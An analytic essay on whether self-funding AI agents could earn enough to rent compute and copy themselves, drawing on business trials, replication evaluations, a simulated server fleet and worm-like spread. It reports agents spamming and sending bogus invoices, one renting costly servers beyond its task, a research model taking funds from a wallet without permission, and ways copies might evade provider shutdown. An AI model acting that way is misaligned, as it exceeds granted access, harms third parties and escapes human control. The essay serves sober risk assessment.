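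The formula also shows that if each copy earns only $24 a day, the population shrinks with every shutdown, because that covers a copy's running costs but not a replacement. In this example, an extra $2 a day per copy is enough to replace the copies lost. If copies lasted three days instead of 30, each would need an extra $20 a day. Copies that earn less than $24 a day can't pay their rent, and they stop when their savings run out.

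The example also assumes that copies pay for computing by the day. If sellers wanted 30 days' rent in advance, each new copy would need $720 on top of the $60, and a copy that was shut down might forfeit what it had prepaid. If copies always kept 30 days prepaid and lost it all on shutdown, the population would halve about every 27 days instead of doubling every 10. Even five days' rent in advance would stop the growth.

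As with botnets, outside money can sustain a population of AI copies that does not pay for itself, but it sustains far fewer copies than bots. If the copies earned nothing, each would cost its sponsor $26 a day in running costs and replacements. A budget of $100 a day would sustain about four of them, or 3,000 bots bought at $1 each if the bots lasted as long as the copies.

These figures are only illustrative, but Qu and colleagues give two similar ones. The AI company MiniMax reported that its M2.5 model could run for about $1 an hour, or $24 a day. A developer reported that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or $29 a day. The cost and the income come from different systems, and the income is for a single week, so they don't show that any agent has made a profit.

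### What have agents earned in tests?

In the most direct tests, researchers have given agents money and asked them to make more. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven leading models each received a computer, a bank account with $300 and up to 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Together they attracted 11 genuine visitors and earned nothing from customers. They spent about $360 on purchases and used about $2,800 worth of computing.

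That is at least $133 per agent per day, more than five times the running cost in the example, even though nearly all the agents chose to sleep most of the time. One slept for over 40 hours straight. The sponsor paid for the computing, so the agents had little reason to economize. An agent that had to cover its own bill might run on a cheaper model.

Some of the agents tried methods that spammers use. Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of job seekers from public threads and sent them repeated offers to rewrite their résumés. Qwen 3.8 ran into limits on its outgoing email, so it sent strangers 50 invoices, worth $12,350 in total, for work they had not ordered. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices and stopped the run.

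An earlier trial gave one agent an existing business, an iPhone app with 61 users. According to Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the app gained five users and no new revenue in 24 hours, and the experiment lost $447. Only about $100 of that came out of the agent's accounts, so most of the loss was presumably the cost of running the model.

Newer models did slightly better in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026. Three models each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. The 15 businesses made 12 sales in 77 hours, and each lost between $18 and $503. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the sales but lost about $200 per business. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but ranked first, with an average loss of $89, mainly because it spent so little.

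Three days is a short time to judge a new business, and many human founders would also have lost money. The rules were also stricter than a criminal's would be. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that the rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying to maximize revenue may find that illicit work pays better, though the agents that sent spam for Bottleneck Labs did not earn anything either.

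### Can agents obtain computers and copy themselves?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on simplified versions of the steps an agent would need to copy itself. These steps include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud company. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of these tests. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

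The models were better at obtaining money and computing than at installing themselves on a new computer and keeping access to it. This is compatible with the business trials, which might perhaps have led one to expect the reverse, because obtaining money in a simplified test is a much narrower task than finding customers who will keep paying. The UK AI Security Institute thought models were unlikely to succeed at copying themselves under real conditions. It had tested models released up to October 2025, so this judgement is already more than a year old.

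#### A fleet of servers that pay rent

The closest test of the rental model used software with fixed spending rules instead of an AI model. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes the software, written for a server that shares freely licensed videos and holds its own Bitcoin. Every 12 hours, the software checks how many days of rent it can afford. If it has enough, it rents another server, installs itself there and gives the new copy 40 percent of its remaining money. If its rent is about to run out, it sends its last funds to the richest server in the fleet.

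The software was tested in a simulation with a private copy of the Bitcoin network and an imitation of a real server marketplace. Each server cost €98 for 30 days, so it needed to earn €3.27 a day to break even.

In one run, the first server received €10,000 and the fleet had no income. The fleet grew to 33 servers within 25 days, but all of them had shut down by day 153. The money was enough to rent one server for about 3,060 days, so starting more servers only used it up faster. An observer in the first month might well have concluded that the fleet was paying for its own growth. The number of copies is therefore poor evidence of self-funding unless one also knows where the money came from.

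In a second run, the servers had an income, and the fleet survived for 510 simulated days, with 268 births and 190 deaths. The simulation paid out ten times the rent, partly because about half the payments failed to arrive. Total payments also rose as the fleet grew, so copies never had to compete for customers. The researchers stopped the income when the fleet reached 60 servers and restarted it when the fleet fell to 40, which kept the number of servers between about 40 and 80.

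The second run shows that the software can keep a fleet going when there is plenty of money. Dogariu and Pouwelse claim no more than that, and they name income from real users as the main unsolved problem.

### Demonstrations and accidents outside the laboratory

People have also released agents that are supposed to support themselves, such as Conway Research's open-source agent Automaton. COAI Research's *Position* quotes Automaton's tagline, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing", and the claim that it is the first AI that can earn its own existence and replicate without a human.

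According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), which covers a February 2026 interview with the project's founder, Sigil Wen, thousands of the agents were already running. They were reportedly trying to make money on prediction markets and by selling software, and used up $1,000 in server credits within minutes. This is good evidence that agents can spend money, but little evidence about whether they can earn it. A population that depends on credits is in the same position as the simulated fleet with its €10,000.

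Some earlier projects did have an income. Qu and colleagues mention Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and Spore.fun, where agents reproduce and compete. Most such projects depended on a single source of money, typically a "meme coin", a cryptocurrency whose price depends mainly on public attention. This income would be hard to multiply by making copies, because the hundredth chatbot with its own coin is unlikely to attract as much attention as the first.

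In a few other cases, agents obtained computing power or money without anyone's approval. In May 2026, an operator asked an agent to scan a hobbyists' network, a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. The agent rented five large servers from Amazon and ran up a $6,531 bill in 24 hours (Cross, 2026, *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*). Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894, and the operator asked the community for donations to pay it.

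The agent evidently had no trouble renting computers, but it used a person's account and earned nothing. A self-funding agent could not afford many such mistakes, since $6,531 would have kept one copy running for about nine months at $24 a day.

In June 2026, an OpenAI research model used someone's crypto wallet without permission to fund its test of a cryptocurrency trading app, according to *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026). It had first tried and failed to get free tokens. The tokens it used belonged to a test network and had little real value, and the model spent them on finishing its task.

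*Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes criminals using a malicious agent to recruit other agents for cryptocurrency mining and look for exposed AI models to hijack. The operation was meant to make money and could grow, but it took its computing from victims instead of renting it.

None of these cases provides evidence that an agent earned money from customers and used the profit to pay for a copy of itself.

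### Agents that spread like worms

An agent that breaks into computers can spread without income, so the rental formula doesn't apply to it. The 2026 paper *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* studies this kind of copying. Zhou and Freeman (2026) estimate in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from copying themselves across cheap household devices such as TV boxes, with the population doubling in days.

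In one of Zhou and Freeman's tests, the model GLM-5.2 spread to all eight emulated Android devices in four out of five trials. Saxton (2026) points out in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that these results are an upper bound, because the devices had an access port that required no password. Zhou and Freeman themselves write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

An agent running on such devices would probably have difficulty earning enough to support itself. The researchers linked 15 TV boxes to run a mid-sized model, which produced 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) a second, or about 34,000 a day. The agents in the seven-model business trial produced about ten times as many tokens a day on average and still earned nothing.

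A population of AI agents could grow by breaking into some computers and renting others, even if neither method was enough by itself. A worm could spread in the same way if its operator also bought installs.

### Sellers can switch copies off

Botnets and self-funding agents both depend on sellers, but the agents depend on them more. A pay-per-install provider's clients may keep the bots they already have after the provider closes, but when a cloud company closes an agent's account, the copies running on that account stop.

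A single decision can therefore end many copies at once. The average lifetime in the formula does not reflect this risk. A population whose copies fail one by one could have the same average lifetime as one that loses every copy on the same day, but only the first would have a chance to replace its losses. Dogariu and Pouwelse relied on a single marketplace and list this as a weakness, since a price rise or an outage there would affect the whole fleet.

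A criminal provider has little interest in checking its clients, but a legal seller such as a cloud company has to deal with complaints, unpaid bills and the police. It can ask for identification or a deposit, and either would raise the cost of starting a copy. In the example, growth would stop if that cost rose from $60 to $180.

Agents also depend on companies other than cloud providers. An agent that runs on another company's AI model can lose access to the model, and one that sells services needs email and a way to take payments. Email limits hampered both Qwen and Grok in the Bottleneck Labs trial, and one provider temporarily blocked Qwen's account. The agents got around the limits by sending invoices through a payment company, which attracted more complaints.

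Qu and colleagues reply that agents could spread across several providers and countries and pay in cryptocurrency. They argue that central control affects how common such agents become but can't rule them out. This seems right, but a few surviving copies would show only that such agents can exist. Whether their population grows depends on how quickly sellers find and close their accounts.

A large botnet could buy every install a provider had to sell, but a few thousand AI agents would be a tiny part of the ordinary cloud computing market and would be unlikely to raise its prices. The agents would be more likely to run out of sellers willing to serve customers who can't prove who they are.

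### Copies compete with each other

The formula assumes that each new copy earns as much as the last. This is unlikely to hold for long if the copies all do the same work. Suppose customers will pay a total of $10,000 a day for one kind of job, and each copy can do $30 worth a day. The first 333 copies all have enough work. After that, each new copy takes work from the others, and growth stops at about 385 copies, when the average income has fallen to $26 a day.

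Ten copies, doubling in number every 10 days, would reach this limit in about two months. To keep growing, they would have to find other kinds of work, each time repeating the step at which the agents in the business trials failed.

*What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tells a story about how a population of agents might get past such limits. A successful agent passes on what it has learned to its copies. One copy learns to work more cheaply, bids below the usual rate and wins more jobs, while another takes on jobs that are too hard, runs out of money and dies. Over time, only copies that can make a profit remain.

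Underbidding would help the first copy that tried it. Once its descendants did the same, they would mostly be underbidding each other, and the customers would benefit instead. Botnet operators who sell stolen data face a similar limit.

#### Who decides to reinvest?

A botnet's operator, not the bots, decides how to spend the money they earn, and may prefer to keep it. A sensible owner of the agents in the example would stop at about 333 copies, leaving a profit of roughly $1,300 a day after rent and replacements. Further copies would add costs but no revenue, and about 50 of them would use up the whole profit. Agents programmed to copy themselves whenever they had a surplus would start those copies anyway.

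Developers may also want a share. Qu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which each copy has its own wallet and pays part of its surplus to the developer, like a tax. They expect arrangements that benefit the developer to appear earlier than fully independent copies. In the example, a 50 percent tax would lengthen the doubling time from 10 days to 42.

Unlike the bots in a botnet, each copy of an agent might also inherit its own rule for reinvesting. Dogariu and Pouwelse tested this by giving each server a level of "caution", which determined how much money it kept in reserve before starting a copy and changed slightly from parent to child. While money was coming in, the less cautious half of the servers reproduced about 50 percent faster. The more cautious half survived no better when the income stopped, and the researchers suspect that the pauses were too short for savings to matter.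 If the result holds more generally, such populations would tend to become more expansionist over time without anyone intending it.

### Should we expect such populations to grow?

Qu and colleagues make the best case that agents will pay for their own copies. Agents can already write software, hold cryptocurrency and rent servers, and the cost of running them is falling. They would need to make money from only one narrow kind of work, and they would not have to be profitable all the time. This last point is stronger for agents than for bots, because an agent can stop renting servers when it has no work and restart later from a stored copy. According to TBPN Digest, Wen expects falling costs to lead eventually to more agents than people.

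The failed business trials are not strong evidence against this view. The three experiments included 23 attempts in total. If one attempt in a hundred found a profitable business, all 23 would fail about 79 percent of the time. A single success could be copied many times, while the failures would disappear.

The first argument against the comparison is the agents' record so far. The UK AI Security Institute judged in 2025 that models were unlikely to copy themselves successfully in real conditions. Bottleneck Labs concluded that a leading agent could "not yet" produce real business results. Qu and colleagues accept that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long periods, and that small errors tend to build up over long tasks.

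Competition from legitimate businesses may be a more lasting obstacle than the agents' lack of skill. When AI models become cheaper or more capable, companies can use them too, and those companies have bank accounts, reputations and bulk discounts on computing. Their prices would fall along with the agents' costs, so the agents might have no more money left over for new copies than before. Dogariu and Pouwelse found that storage on their fleet would cost about ten times the commercial rate, although that rate excludes bandwidth and some other costs. They concluded that the fleet's storage would suit only people who wanted to keep material online that others might remove.

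Botnets avoid this problem because they don't pay for their computers. The highest income in the botnet comparison, 30 cents per machine per day, would cover less than a tenth of the rent on one of Dogariu and Pouwelse's servers. A self-funding agent has to earn many times more from each computer, by doing either work that customers value or work that legitimate companies refuse to do.

Small populations of agents funded by a sponsor or by one unusual source of income seem plausible soon. Sustained growth seems much less likely while agents have to pay full price for computing and compete with companies that use the same models. This could change quickly, because a modest increase in profit margin has a large effect on growth. Qu and colleagues want tests that measure an agent's revenue and running costs together, which would be needed to detect such a change.
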